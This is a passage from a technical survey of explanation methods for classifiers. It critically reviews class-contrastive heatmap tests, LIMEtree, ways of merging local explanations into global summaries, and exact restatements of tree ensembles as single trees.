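Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, measured how much a heatmap changes when it is made for a different class. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and made two heatmaps for each, one for the class that the network VGG16 gave the highest probability and one for the class it gave the lowest (in one photograph, a corgi and a black widow spider). They reasoned that the map for a class not in the picture should be uninformative, so the rank correlation between the two maps should be near zero. For guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, two methods that send a modified signal back from the output to the image, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer they tested. A contrastive version of excitation backpropagation came closest to zero. Grad-CAM and two other methods had negative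 correlations.

A correlation near 1 between the maps for two classes is hard to defend when one class is a corgi and the other a spider. The negative correlations are less worrying because classes compete for probability. The pixels that make "corgi" more likely tend to make other classes less likely, and maps that keep track of sign should reflect this, so zero correlation is a doubtful target. As a remedy, Rebuffi and colleagues also proposed training the network for one small step on the class in question before computing the map. This weakened the correlations for nearly all methods, but the new map comes from a slightly different network, so a weaker correlation does not show better fidelity to the original.

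With ordinary photographs, it is hard to know whether the model uses different evidence for two classes. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by creating the evidence themselves. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted a small patch until it raised the output for class A while leaving the output for class B nearly unchanged. A good method should highlight the patch when explaining A but not when explaining B. In another version, they added two patches, one for each class, and a good method should highlight the patch for whichever class it is explaining.

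With two patches, their measure is the share of highlighting that the two maps have in common, which is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if the method switches completely. With one patch, it is the correlation, across images, between how strongly the two maps highlight the patch relative to the background. Lower is better for both:

| Method | How it works | Two patches | One patch |
|---|---|---|---|
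| Extremal Perturbation | Finds the smallest region that preserves the prediction | 0.039 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the network's internal feature maps by the class's gradients | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| IBA | Replaces internal features with noise and keeps the informative ones | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a reference image and the input | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| DeepSHAP | Approximates SHAP scores by backpropagation | 0.507 | 0.934 |
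| Guided backpropagation | Sends a modified gradient back to the pixels | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| FullGrad | Combines gradients and biases from all layers | 0.931 | 0.951 |

Extremal Perturbation was the best method with two patches and failed with one. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removing features may converge on the only predictive region in the image, even if it predicts another class. A typical photograph contains evidence for only a few of the 1,000 classes, so for most classes the one-patch test is more relevant than the two-patch test. The patches look nothing like normal training images, and the optimisation makes them only approximately neutral for the other class. I still give these results more weight than a comparison of maps for natural images, because the right answer for the patches is known in advance.

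Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, made a more practical comparison, between the heatmaps for each image's two most probable classes. They sampled 1,000 images per dataset, kept those that the network classified correctly, and measured how many of the top 5% of pixels the two heatmaps shared. They then tested whether the median overlap was significantly below one half. On ImageNet, it was not for 10 of the 20 combinations of five existing methods and four networks.

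Their own method, also called CASE, modifies Grad-CAM. It takes the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the network's internal feature maps, and averages the same gradients for the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It then removes from the target's gradient everything that points in the direction of that average:

γ⊥ = γ − (⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄

Here γ is the target's gradient and γ̄ is the average for the confused classes. What remains determines the heatmap. To check fidelity, Williamson and colleagues blanked out the top 5% of pixels for the correct class and recorded how far the network's confidence fell, in percentage points (a larger fall is better):

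| Method | Networks with overlap below half | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 1 of 4 | 17.0 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 19.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| LayerCAM | 2 of 4 | 16.9 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3 of 4 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Score-CAM | 3 of 4 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CASE | 4 of 4 | 20.5 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |

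CASE passed the overlap test on every network, and its fidelity was mostly indistinguishable from that of the other methods. It was significantly more faithful than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM on ConvNeXt, and significantly less faithful than LayerCAM and Score-CAM on VGG. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as beating CASE on VGG, but the figures show the reverse.

The overlap test is lenient. Two random maps would share about 5% of their top pixels, so a method can pass with nine times the overlap expected by chance. Random maps would also pass easily, so low overlap alone is not evidence of fidelity. The confidence test could supply that evidence, but Williamson and colleagues applied it only to the map for the correct class. Their experiments show that CASE gives the runner-up class a different map, but not whether that map is right.

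CASE also differs mathematically from the softmax formula. Both subtract something based on the other classes' gradients, but CASE removes a direction, which does not cancel a function that all the scores share. For example, if we apply the CASE formula to the second lender's slopes for "decline", with "refer" and "approve" as the confused classes, years in the job keeps a slope of about +0.06, even though it has exactly zero effect on the probability.

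### When are similar maps a mistake?

Two classes can depend on the same evidence. A network may give a high score to "tiger shark" or "great white shark" only when the image contains a fin and open water, and a faithful heatmap for each score would then highlight the fin and the water. These maps would be wrong only if used to explain why the network chose one shark over the other. Identical maps can also be correct when the same pixels raise one class's score and lower the other's, and the maps show only the size of the effect.

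One of the CASE experiments suggests that shared evidence does not fully explain why heatmaps for different classes look similar. On DenseNet, all five existing methods passed the overlap test when Williamson and colleagues computed the heatmaps from the last convolutional layer. When they used the final normalisation layer, four of the five failed. The network's probabilities were the same in both cases, so its reliance on shared evidence cannot have changed. At least some of the similarity must come from how the methods build their maps.

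A better test is to hide the highlighted region and see how the scores of both classes change. Suppose the network gives "tiger shark" a probability of 0.60, "great white" 0.30 and everything else 0.10. Hiding the fin lowers both shark scores by 3, and the probabilities become about 0.21, 0.10 and 0.69. The ratio between the two sharks is still two to one, so the fin is shared evidence and belongs on both maps. Hiding the stripes lowers only the tiger shark's score, by 1, and the probabilities become about 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. The stripes therefore belong on the tiger shark's map and do not support "great white".

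The example also shows why confidence tests can penalise a method like CASE. Hiding the fin lowers the probability of "tiger shark" by 39 points and hiding the stripes lowers it by only 24, although only the stripes distinguish the two sharks. Williamson and colleagues give a similar explanation for their VGG results. An evaluator who tracked the ratio of the two sharks' probabilities would rank the stripes first.

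### One tree for several classes

Instead of making separate explanations and checking whether they agree, one can derive them all from a single surrogate. This is the idea of LIMEtree, which Sokol and Flach first described in *LIMEtree* (2020) and evaluated more recently on five datasets. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into *d* segments and make altered copies in which some segments are black. There are 2^*d* possible copies, counting the original.
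2. Run the model on each copy and record the probabilities of all the classes of interest.
3. Fit one decision tree that splits on whether a segment is visible. Each leaf stores a probability for every class, averaged over the copies that reach it.
4. Keep adding splits until the error falls below a level that the user has chosen.

The error for a set of classes *C* is an average over the copies *x*′, weighted by closeness to the original as in LIME:

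*L* = Σ ω(*x*′) × ½ Σ over *k* in *C* of (*fₖ*(*x*′) − *gₖ*(*x*′))² / Σ ω(*x*′)

Here *f* is the model, *g* is the tree and ω is the weight. The squared gaps add up to at most 2, when the model and the tree assign probability 1 to different classes, so the ½ keeps the error between 0 and 1.

For the photograph of the dog and the ball, LIME produces a separate list of weights for each of the three classes. The lists show that the ball counts against both breeds and the dog's face counts in favour of both, but Sokol and Flach found it difficult to tell from them how the model distinguishes the breeds. A tree with two levels of splits shows all three classes together. "Tennis ball" scores highest when the ball is visible. If the ball is hidden, the two breeds score almost equally, and the dog's face puts "golden retriever" ahead.

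That small tree is consistent across classes but not very faithful. With only the ball hidden, the model gives "golden retriever" 97%, far from level with "Labrador retriever". The tree is probably unfaithful because each leaf averages over many copies, including those in which other parts of the dog are also black.

Sokol and Flach offer two ways to make the tree exact. The first, which takes less computation, replaces each leaf's averages with the model's actual probabilities for the copy in that leaf with the fewest hidden segments. The tree is then exactly right for one copy per leaf, which is enough for its decision rules and for statements such as "if the ball were hidden, the answer would be golden retriever", but it can still be wrong about the other copies. The second way is to grow the tree until every copy has its own leaf, which makes it exact for all of them. This takes 1,024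 leaves with 10 segments and more than a million with 20. The tree is then a lookup table of the model's answers, although one can still extract short explanations from it.

Both guarantees require that each combination of visible segments correspond to exactly one input. This holds for images and text but not for tables of numbers, where LIMEtree groups values into ranges, so "income between $25,000 and $40,000" covers many applicants. The guarantees are also local, because they cover only altered copies of one instance. They also depend on what the method puts in place of a hidden segment.

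Sokol and Flach explained the top three classes on three image datasets and two tabular ones. They let LIME use every feature, which maximizes its fidelity. The ordinary tree was more faithful than LIME on both kinds of data at two-thirds of its maximum depth. The tree with corrected leaves needed three-quarters of its maximum depth to beat LIME on images, and did poorly on tabular data even at full depth. The complete tree had no error on images and some error on tabular data.

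Sokol and Flach describe the first result as better fidelity at two-thirds of LIME's complexity, but that comparison favors the tree. With 12 segments, a tree of depth 8 can have 256 leaves with three probabilities each, while LIME uses 12 weights and a constant for each of three classes, or 39 numbers. Some of the tree's advantage surely comes from its size. But even a small tree is consistent, because it bases all its explanations on the same splits, and if it covers every class, the averages in each leaf add up to 1.

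### A test based on class prototypes

*A-FMI* tests many classes in another way. Its explanations give each of a network's internal feature maps an importance for a given class. The test averages these importances over all the training images of each class to get a prototype for that class. For each validation image that the network classified correctly, it then computes the importances for the image's own class and finds the prototype they most resemble. The explanation passes if that prototype belongs to the right class. The pass rate was 86.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10 classes, and 88.4% on ImageNet, where random guessing among 1,000 prototypes would succeed 0.1% of the time.

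These figures show that the important feature maps are similar across images of the same class and differ between classes. The paper concludes that the method achieves global faithfulness "to some extent", but the test gives little support for this, because the explanation depends on the class that the test is meant to recover. A method that returned the same random list of numbers for every image of a class, with a different list for each class, would always pass without describing the network.

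Something similar can happen with a real network. If a single layer of weights connects the averaged feature maps to the class scores, as in ResNet-50, then the importance of each feature map for a class is a fixed weight, so every image would match its prototype perfectly. The ImageNet test used VGG19, which has several such layers, so the importances could vary from image to image. A failure to match the prototype in that test is also ambiguous, because the network might recognise an unusual photograph of a dog by unusual features, and a faithful explanation would then differ from the prototype.

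The test also uses only one explanation per image, the one for the correct class. The explanations of the other 999 classes could all be wrong without changing the result. To test those, an evaluator would have to change the feature maps that the method ranks as important for each class and measure how that class's probability changes.

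## Can local explanations be assembled into a faithful account of the whole model?

No auditor can read all of the lender's 3,000 attributions. Researchers have tried to condense such collections by averaging the explanations, merging them into rules, showing a few representative ones, or keeping a handful of local surrogates to stand in for the rest. Each method discards or generalises something, so the shorter account can be unfaithful even if every local explanation was faithful. It therefore needs its own test, preferably on instances not used to build it.

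### Picking and averaging explanations

The LIME paper included a method for choosing which explanations to show, called SP-LIME (the SP stands for "submodular pick"). Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a person has time for only *B* explanations. They arrange the local weights in a table *W*, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature, ignore the signs, and give each feature *j* an overall importance:

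*Iⱼ* = √( Σᵢ |*Wᵢⱼ*| )

SP-LIME scores a set of explanations by the total importance of the features that appear in it at least once. Finding the best set of *B* explanations is computationally hard, so SP-LIME builds the set greedily, each time adding the explanation that raises the score most. The resulting score is at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best possible score.

This score measures how many important features the reader will see, not the share of instances that an explanation applies to, which is also called coverage. The chosen instances can still leave out some features. In the paper's toy example, the two documents chosen from five contain four of the five words. In one of its experiments, people saw ten documents with ten highlighted words each, so at most 100 different ones.

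SP-LIME also ignores the signs of feature scores. For the lender's "refer" class, income has a positive score for poor applicants and a negative score for rich ones. Once SP-LIME has picked a poor applicant, it counts income as covered, so a rich applicant with the same three features adds nothing to coverage. The auditor could then conclude that a higher income always makes a referral more likely.

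Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the chosen explanations help people. Crowd workers who saw SP-LIME's picks were better at telling which of two text classifiers would work on new data than workers who saw random picks. In another experiment, workers deleted words they thought a classifier should not use. They deleted an average of 200 words with SP-LIME's picks and 157 with random ones, and the classifiers retrained after seeing SP-LIME's picks did better on new web pages. These results are useful, but they don't measure whether the picked explanations describe the model's behaviour on instances nobody saw.

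Averaging uses all the explanations. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, build LIME explanations at many instances and then compute, for each feature *i* and class *y*,

*S_y*(*i*) = mean of |*wᵢ*| × ( |*wᵢ*| / Σₖ |*wₖ*| )

The mean covers only explanations that give feature *i* a non-zero weight, for instances that the model assigns to class *y*. The fraction is the feature's share of all the weight in its explanation, so a weight counts for more when it is larger relative to the other weights in that explanation.

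The mean leaves out explanations that do not use the feature, so rare features can rank very high. Suppose the absolute values of the weights in each explanation add up to 1. A feature that appears in a single explanation with weight 0.8 scores 0.64, while one that appears in all 1,000 with weight 0.5 scores only 0.25. SP-LIME's importance formula reverses the ranking, with scores of about 0.9 and 22. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell how many instances they describe. These scores, too, omit the signs of the weights, and no list of scores predicts what the model will do with a new instance.

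Ahern and colleagues asked people to compare class-level images for handwritten digits and pick the one that best highlighted the pixels that distinguish each digit from the other nine. NormLIME got 939 of the 1,660 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient methods 283 between them. The participants could not check what the network used, so their votes are evidence of plausibility. In a second test, the researchers kept the top-ranked features and retrained. This test is more objective, but it evaluates a new network. It shows that the features are useful for the task, but the original network may have solved the task differently.

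### Merging explanations into rules

Rules are easier to test because they can make predictions. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with one rule per explained instance and merges them gradually. At each step it ranks pairs of rule sets by similarity, draws a batch of data, and merges the most similar pair that passes a Bayesian information criterion test, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. When no pair passes, it stops merging and drops the rules with the lowest fidelity. The published version handles only two-class problems.

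A merged rule can apply to cases that none of the original rules covered. Suppose one rule says "decline if debt is above $20,000 and income is below $35,000", and another says "decline if debt is above $18,000 and income is below $30,000". Merging them might produce "decline if debt is above $18,000 and income is below $35,000", which covers an applicant who owes $19,000 and earns $34,000, although neither local rule did. Dropping rules can raise the average fidelity of those that remain while leaving some instances without any rule.

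CFIRE, the method from Müller and colleagues whose completeness requirement came up earlier, is more cautious about generalising. It builds the rules for each class separately:

1. Take a sample of instances and select those that the model assigns to the class.
2. Run a local attribution method on each and mark a feature as important if it has more than 1% of the total weight.
3. Find the closed frequent itemsets. These are sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of the explanations and that cannot grow without losing some of those explanations.
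4. For each set, draw the smallest box (a range of values for each feature) that contains the instances behind it. If the box also contains too many instances of other classes, split it with a small decision tree.
5. Choose boxes greedily until they cover the instances of the class. Each chosen box becomes a rule.

The third step keeps the number of candidates manageable by dropping redundant sets. Suppose the explanations of 60 declined applicants mark both debt and income as important, and the explanations of another 30 mark only debt. The set {income} is redundant because every explanation that contains income also contains debt, so CFIRE keeps {debt} and {debt, income}. Dropping redundant sets also favours more specific rules, since a box with limits on both features is narrower than one with a limit on income alone.

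The boxes never extend beyond the sample, which avoids unsupported claims but reduces coverage. If the largest debt among the declined applicants was $60,000, the rule stops there, and someone who owes $70,000 may get no rule at all.

Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 tabular datasets, 700 in total, and scored the rules on held-out data. Precision is how often a rule that applies agrees with the network, and the F1 score also penalises instances that no rule covers. They compared CFIRE with two versions of Anchors, one limited to the same number of rules and one unlimited, and with CEGA, another method that looks for features that are important together but works only with two classes. These are the averages of their results over the seven datasets in each group:

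| Datasets | Method | F1 | Precision | Rules | Complete rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | CFIRE | 0.86 | 0.88 | 9.8 | 97% |
| | Anchors, same size | 0.54 | 0.82 | 9.5 | 18% |
| | Anchors, unlimited | 0.87 | 0.88 | 30.4 | 96% |
| | CEGA | 0.37 | 0.66 | 22.5 | 9% |
| Three or more | CFIRE | 0.72 | 0.81 | 17.5 | 99% |
| | Anchors, same size | 0.62 | 0.79 | 15.6 | 21% |
| | Anchors, unlimited | 0.76 | 0.80 | 27.5 | 86% |

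CFIRE failed to give a complete rule set for 13 of the 700 networks, compared with 564 for Anchors limited to the same size and 65 for unlimited Anchors. Part of that advantage comes from CFIRE's design, because it generates rules for each class in turn, while Anchors selects from one common pool. CFIRE also came close to unlimited Anchors in F1 with far fewer rules, which is the stronger result.

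Completeness is a weak requirement, though. On a three-class dataset called autouniv, CFIRE's rules agreed with the network only 44% of the time when they applied, yet 48 of the 50 rule sets counted as complete because 44% is better than chance. Coverage was also weak on some multi-class datasets, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. On the wine dataset, for example, precision was 0.85 but F1 was only 0.66.

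High agreement does not show that the rules give the right reasons. CFIRE can start from attributions by KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), LIME or Integrated Gradients, and it keeps the rule set that is most accurate on the sample. For one network that predicts whether people will donate blood, the rules based on LIME identified donors by a recent donation and a fairly large total amount given. The rules based on Integrated Gradients identified donors by a very large total amount alone and used recency only to describe non-donors. Their F1 scores were 0.899 and 0.895, respectively. An auditor who saw only one set would have no reason, based on its fidelity score, to suspect that the other existed.

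Merged rules can also diverge from the local explanations they were built from. For instances where a rule and the network agreed, Müller and colleagues measured the share of the rule's features that the local explanation had marked as important. On one breast cancer dataset, this share was only 31% for rules based on LIME, although their F1 was 0.82. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) addresses this problem by training a readable global model to agree with local statements about what would change a prediction. The paper includes a warning that such a model is a proxy and may not fully reproduce the original's reasoning.

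### A few local models in place of hundreds

The procedure in *ExplainReduce* leaves the local explanations unchanged and throws most of them away. It works with any local explanation that can make predictions for other instances, such as a weighted sum of features. The researchers generate several hundred of these local models and calculate the error of every one on every training instance. They then choose a small "proxy set" *S* that minimises

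*L*(*S*) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ min over *i* in *S* of ℓ( *gᵢ*(*xⱼ*), *f*(*xⱼ*) )

where *f* is the original model, *gᵢ* is a local model and ℓ is the error. In words, each instance uses whichever proxy is best for it, and *L* is the average of those errors. A second version maximises coverage, the share of instances for which at least one proxy is within a chosen tolerance, and a third balances the two aims. All three add proxies greedily, with the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME (for the first version, it applies to the reduction in error).

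The minimum in this formula inflates training scores. Suppose a two-class classifier is always nearly certain. A proxy that always predicts "approve" and another that always predicts "decline" would together have almost no error and full coverage, because for each applicant, one of them matches the model. But nobody could tell which proxy to use without first running the model.

For new instances, the researchers therefore had to pick a proxy without seeing the model's answer, so they used the proxy of the most similar training instance. On this harder test, as few as five proxies matched or beat a full set of 500 local models on most of the 12 tabular datasets. Error fell quickly up to about five proxies and then levelled off. Enlarging the initial collection beyond a few hundred local models also made little difference, so the researchers didn't need to explain every instance before reducing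 the set.

In one example, the researchers reduced 500 explanations of a particle-physics classifier to four proxies. The classifier separates jets of particles produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. The proxies gave high weight to jet width, which fits the physics, because gluon jets tend to be wider. A synthetic dataset allowed a better check because it was generated from four known linear formulas, and the proxies for it closely resembled those formulas.

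Matching the full set of local models means little if the full set is inaccurate. On census data, a single linear model had a lower average error on test instances than the full sets of local models, although its error was within tolerance for only about 60% of instances. The local models did better on the training data, so the problem was probably matching new people to the right model. *ExplainReduce* reports coverage only for training instances, where the choice of proxy uses the model's prediction, so readers can't tell what share of new instances would get an acceptable explanation.

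The same experiments tested two of the earlier methods on held-out instances, using SP-LIME's picks and GLocalX's merged rules to predict the model's output. ExplainReduce matched or beat both, except on a dataset of telescope observations, where GLocalX was slightly ahead. GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds, while the other two took a few seconds.

A proxy set has no boundaries marking where each local model applies. Methods that fit a surrogate directly to the whole model can provide these boundaries. For example, *GLEAMS* (2024) divides the input space into rectangular cells with one linear model in each.

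### Rules that depend on the model's answer

In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) assemble rules for a network that classifies the nodes of a graph. In the Cora dataset, for example, each node is a scientific paper, the links are citations, the features are words, and the classes are seven research topics. The network, a simple graph convolution (SGC), combines the words of each paper with those of papers up to two citations away, then computes a weighted sum for each topic.

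The method begins with an abductive explanation of each node, which is a set of facts that guarantees the prediction whatever the other facts are, and from which nothing can be removed. The facts here are pairs such as "this neighbouring paper contains the word *protein*". Because the network's scores are sums, one can calculate how much each pair helps the predicted class against a rival class. Call this amount δ. For a set of pairs *S*, the worst-case lead over the rival is

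lead = Σ in *S* of δ + Σ outside *S* of min(0, δ)

The algorithm starts with all the pairs and removes them one at a time, putting a pair back if removing it could change the network's answer. It then describes each node by the words in its explanation and their distance, as in "*protein* appears in the explanation, one citation away". Finally, it trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these descriptions, and each path through the tree becomes a rule.

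Cavalcante and Rocha compared the rules with those from LogicXGNN, an earlier method, on held-out nodes:

| Dataset | Fidelity, new method | Rules | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (synthetic) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The new rules are fewer and agree with the network more often on all three citation datasets. On Cora, the ten most widely applicable rules covered 80% of the papers, compared with 35% for LogicXGNN. Each rule has about eight conditions, so the rules are not especially short.

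But these fidelity figures are hard to interpret, because the rules apply to a paper's explanation, not directly to its words, and computing that explanation requires the network's weights and its predicted topic. If a pair's δ is zero or negative against every rival, removing it leaves every lead unchanged, so the algorithm always drops it. Every word that survives must therefore favour the predicted topic over at least one rival. With only two topics, a single surviving word would reveal the prediction, and a tree that had memorised which topic each word favours could score 100%. With Cora's seven topics, each word gives only partial information about the prediction, but the median explanation contains 32 pairs.

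The held-out test measures how well the tree recovers the network's answer from an explanation of that answer. LogicXGNN takes its conditions directly from the network's internal representation of a node and the shape of its neighbourhood, so the comparison is uneven. The sufficiency measure of Dasgupta and colleagues would exclude the tree's rules, since it requires that one can tell from the instance alone whether an explanation applies. A simple check would be to train the same tree on the words that occur in each paper and its neighbours, whether or not they appear in the explanation. Cavalcante and Rocha mention this kind of description as an alternative but do not report its fidelity.

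The rules can still be useful as a summary of what the network uses as evidence for each topic. They are less useful for predicting the network's answer, because anyone who can compute the explanation already knows that answer.

### When the summary itself goes untested

*L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) summarises classifiers of time series, such as recordings of heartbeats. It fits a linear surrogate around each series, which gives a local explanation in terms of events (a rising or falling trend, a peak, a trough). It then groups similar events from different series, picks representative series much as SP-LIME does, and averages the events in each group. The result is a chart for each class showing events such as a peak at a certain time and height, each with a standard deviation and an importance.

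The paper reports that this summary has stable "global faithfulness", defined as

*GF* = (1/|*S*|) Σ over *x* in *S* of *F*(*x*)

Here *S* is the set of selected series, and *F*(*x*) is the *R*² of the local surrogate for series *x*, the share of the variation in the classifier's output near *x* that the surrogate accounts for. The formula does not include the merged groups, average times or importances, so swapping the charts for healthy and diseased heartbeats would not change the global faithfulness.

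Mekonnen and colleagues' main result is that global faithfulness hardly changed when they varied how aggressively they merged events. For one network on heartbeat data, it was 0.784 with the least merging and 0.792 with the most. They conclude that their method, L2GTX, compresses the explanations without losing faithfulness. But merging can affect this score only by changing which series the algorithm selects, so the score would probably have been just as stable if merging had ruined the summary.

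Local surrogates also have modest scores, from about 0.50 to 0.83 across six datasets and two types of network. In the worst case, they fail to account for about half of the variation even close to the series they explain.

The only evidence about the charts themselves is, again, that they look plausible. For measurements of coffee beans, the charts emphasise high peaks for Robusta and lower peaks and troughs for Arabica, as chemists would expect. A test of fidelity would use the charts to predict the classifier's answer on series that L2GTX had not seen, for instance by checking which class's events each new series contains. Members of the same team had earlier summarised time-series classifiers with decision trees built on similar events, which can be tested this way directly.

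### Do the results carry over to images and text?

Of these methods, CFIRE and ExplainReduce have the most convincing tests, because the tests score the assembled explanation on new instances without giving it the model's answer. But both test sets come from the same data as the training sets, and the main results are averages that do not show fidelity for each class. Either method could therefore still give poor explanations for the lender's 3% of referred applicants.

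Nearly all of this evidence also comes from tabular data, where local explanations are easier to combine. The column "income" means the same thing for every applicant, so its weights can be compared or averaged. A patch in the top left corner of one photograph has no counterpart in the next, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues left SP-LIME for images to future work. NormLIME could average over pixels because the handwritten digits in MNIST are all centered in the same small grid.

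CFIRE and ExplainReduce are both hard to apply to photographs. The widest table in the CFIRE tests had 57 features, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000, and a reader would learn nothing from a rule that limits the brightness of pixel 31,207 to a certain range. ExplainReduce has to apply each local model to other instances, but LIME's surrogate for a photograph is a weighted sum over that photograph's segments, so it can't make predictions for any other photograph. ExplainReduce also needs a sensible way to find the most similar training instance, which is harder for photographs than for loan applications.

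Text is an intermediate case, since a word can have its own column in a table. Cora has 1,433 such columns and Citeseer 3,703, so the graph rules show that a method can condense explanations over thousands of words. But that network gives each word a fixed weight for each topic. In a language model, the effect of a word such as "bank" depends on the words around it, so its weight in one sentence may be a poor predictor of its weight in another.

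For images, one alternative is to assemble explanations from neurons, which keep their place in the network from one image to the next. A neuron could therefore serve as a column in a table, as "income" does. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a method that finds the neurons relevant to a prediction and uses other images to show what each one responds to. We would then need to test whether rules built from these neurons predict the network's answers, and whether the images chosen for each neuron describe it correctly.

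## Which models and methods can be explained exactly on every input?

The surest way to explain every input exactly is to use a model that people can read. If the lender replaces its classifier with the three-part surrogate rule ("decline if debt exceeds half of income", and so on), the rule is both the model and its explanation. It covers every applicant and all three classes, so it has global fidelity in both the whole-model and the case-by-case sense.

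Short rule lists and small decision trees have this property, and so do additive models, which add up one curve per feature:

score = *b* + *g*₁(income) + *g*₂(debt) + *g*₃(years in job)

Anyone can plot the curves and read off what each feature contributes to any applicant's score. With three classes, the model has three scores and nine curves.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that for important decisions, people should use models that can be explained exactly instead of explaining opaque ones. One of its examples is COMPAS, a tool that uses more than 130 facts about each person to predict reoffending. A list of three rules based only on age and number of past crimes is equally accurate.

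Exact explanation requires restricting the model, which may make it less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy has to fall, and reports that algorithms differed by at most 1% in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The gap was also small in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where an additive model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 90.0% of the time and the best opaque model did so 91.7% of the time. The gap was much larger for a survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. According to *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), a single decision tree accounted for 28% of the variation in household income among new respondents, against 55% for an ensemble of 500 trees. Single trees are weak predictors, though, and a more accurate readable model might have narrowed that gap.

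*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) warns that many supposedly interpretable designs later turned out to give unfaithful explanations. A printed rule list avoids this problem because it is the entire computation, but a network with one readable component does not, since the other components also affect the output.

### Would a perfect explanation just be the model again?

Rudin argues against explaining opaque models on the grounds that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original. She concludes that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader can't tell which.

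An explanation could equal a model on every input and still be easier to read, just as 6*x* is easier to read than 3*x* + 2*x* + *x* but gives the same answer for every *x*. Rudin partly allows for this by remarking that the original model would then count as interpretable. The practical advice also still holds, because a lender with an exact and readable restatement could use it and discard the original. But it doesn't follow that every explanation of an opaque model is wrong, because a readable restatement may exist.

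Like Potyka and colleagues, Rudin points out that a surrogate can match a model on the available data while using different features, for instance race instead of age and criminal history. Exact agreement on every possible input rules this out, because changing only a person's race can change the surrogate's answer but not the answer of a model that doesn't use race.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) gives a different reply. It argues that a partly false explanation can be useful, since people learn from scientific models that also contain deliberate simplifications. It adds that an interpretable model is only a simplification of the world. That comparison confuses an explanation's fidelity to the model with the model's accuracy about the world. Someone who reads the lender's rule may learn little about who repays loans, but knows exactly whom the lender will decline. The reply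 is a reasonable defence of approximate explanations, but it abandons exactness as a requirement.

### Rewriting a tree ensemble as one tree

Tree ensembles are the clearest case of a model that can be restated exactly. An ensemble combines the answers of many decision trees, often by majority vote. Suppose a second lender uses three trees with one question each. The first votes to decline if debt is above $20,000, the second if income is below $35,000, and the third if the applicant has been in the job for less than two years.

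*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) gives a way to turn any such ensemble into a single tree:

1. Start with the first tree and attach a copy of the second tree to each of its leaves.
2. Attach a copy of the third tree to every leaf of the result, and continue until all the trees are in.
3. Each path now passes through one leaf of every original tree, so count the votes along it and label the final leaf with the winner.

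For the lender's three trees, this produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves, or 6 if we drop questions that can no longer change the result. The new tree gives the same answer as the ensemble for every applicant.

The combined tree can be very large, with up to *m*^ℓ leaves for ℓ trees of up to *m* leaves each. The ensemble in the income survey had 500 trees with up to 64 leaves each, so its combined tree could have up to 64⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰³, leaves. A list of at most 500 × 64 = 32,000 rules, one per leaf, also describes that ensemble exactly, but to get a prediction, a reader would have to find the 500 rules that apply and add up their outputs.

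Many leaves of the combined tree are redundant, so a much smaller equivalent tree may exist. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) search for the smallest tree that matches the ensemble on the entire feature space, which they describe as "a new representation of the same classifier". They collect all the thresholds that the ensemble uses for each feature. These thresholds divide the space into cells within which the ensemble's prediction is constant. With nine thresholds per feature, there are 10³ = 1,000 cells for three features and 10²⁰ for 20 features, however many trees the ensemble has.

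A region made up of several cells needs no further questions if the ensemble gives the same answer in all of them. Otherwise, the algorithm tries every threshold as the next question and keeps the best:

depth(region) = min over thresholds of [ 1 + max( depth(left part), depth(right part) ) ]

Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree that matches the ensemble on every input is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard. Their algorithm still found provably smallest trees for many datasets of practical interest.

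Such a tree meets the full criterion, but according to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for Interpretability* (2023), it can grow too large to interpret and contain many regions that do not help classify actual samples. Those regions arise because an exact tree must match the ensemble even on combinations of features that no actual sample has. A milder option is to remove trees from the ensemble while checking that its answers stay the same on every possible input, as the algorithm in *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) does. The result is still an ensemble, though a smaller one, so this helps mainly with memory and speed.

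### Rewriting a ReLU network as linear regions

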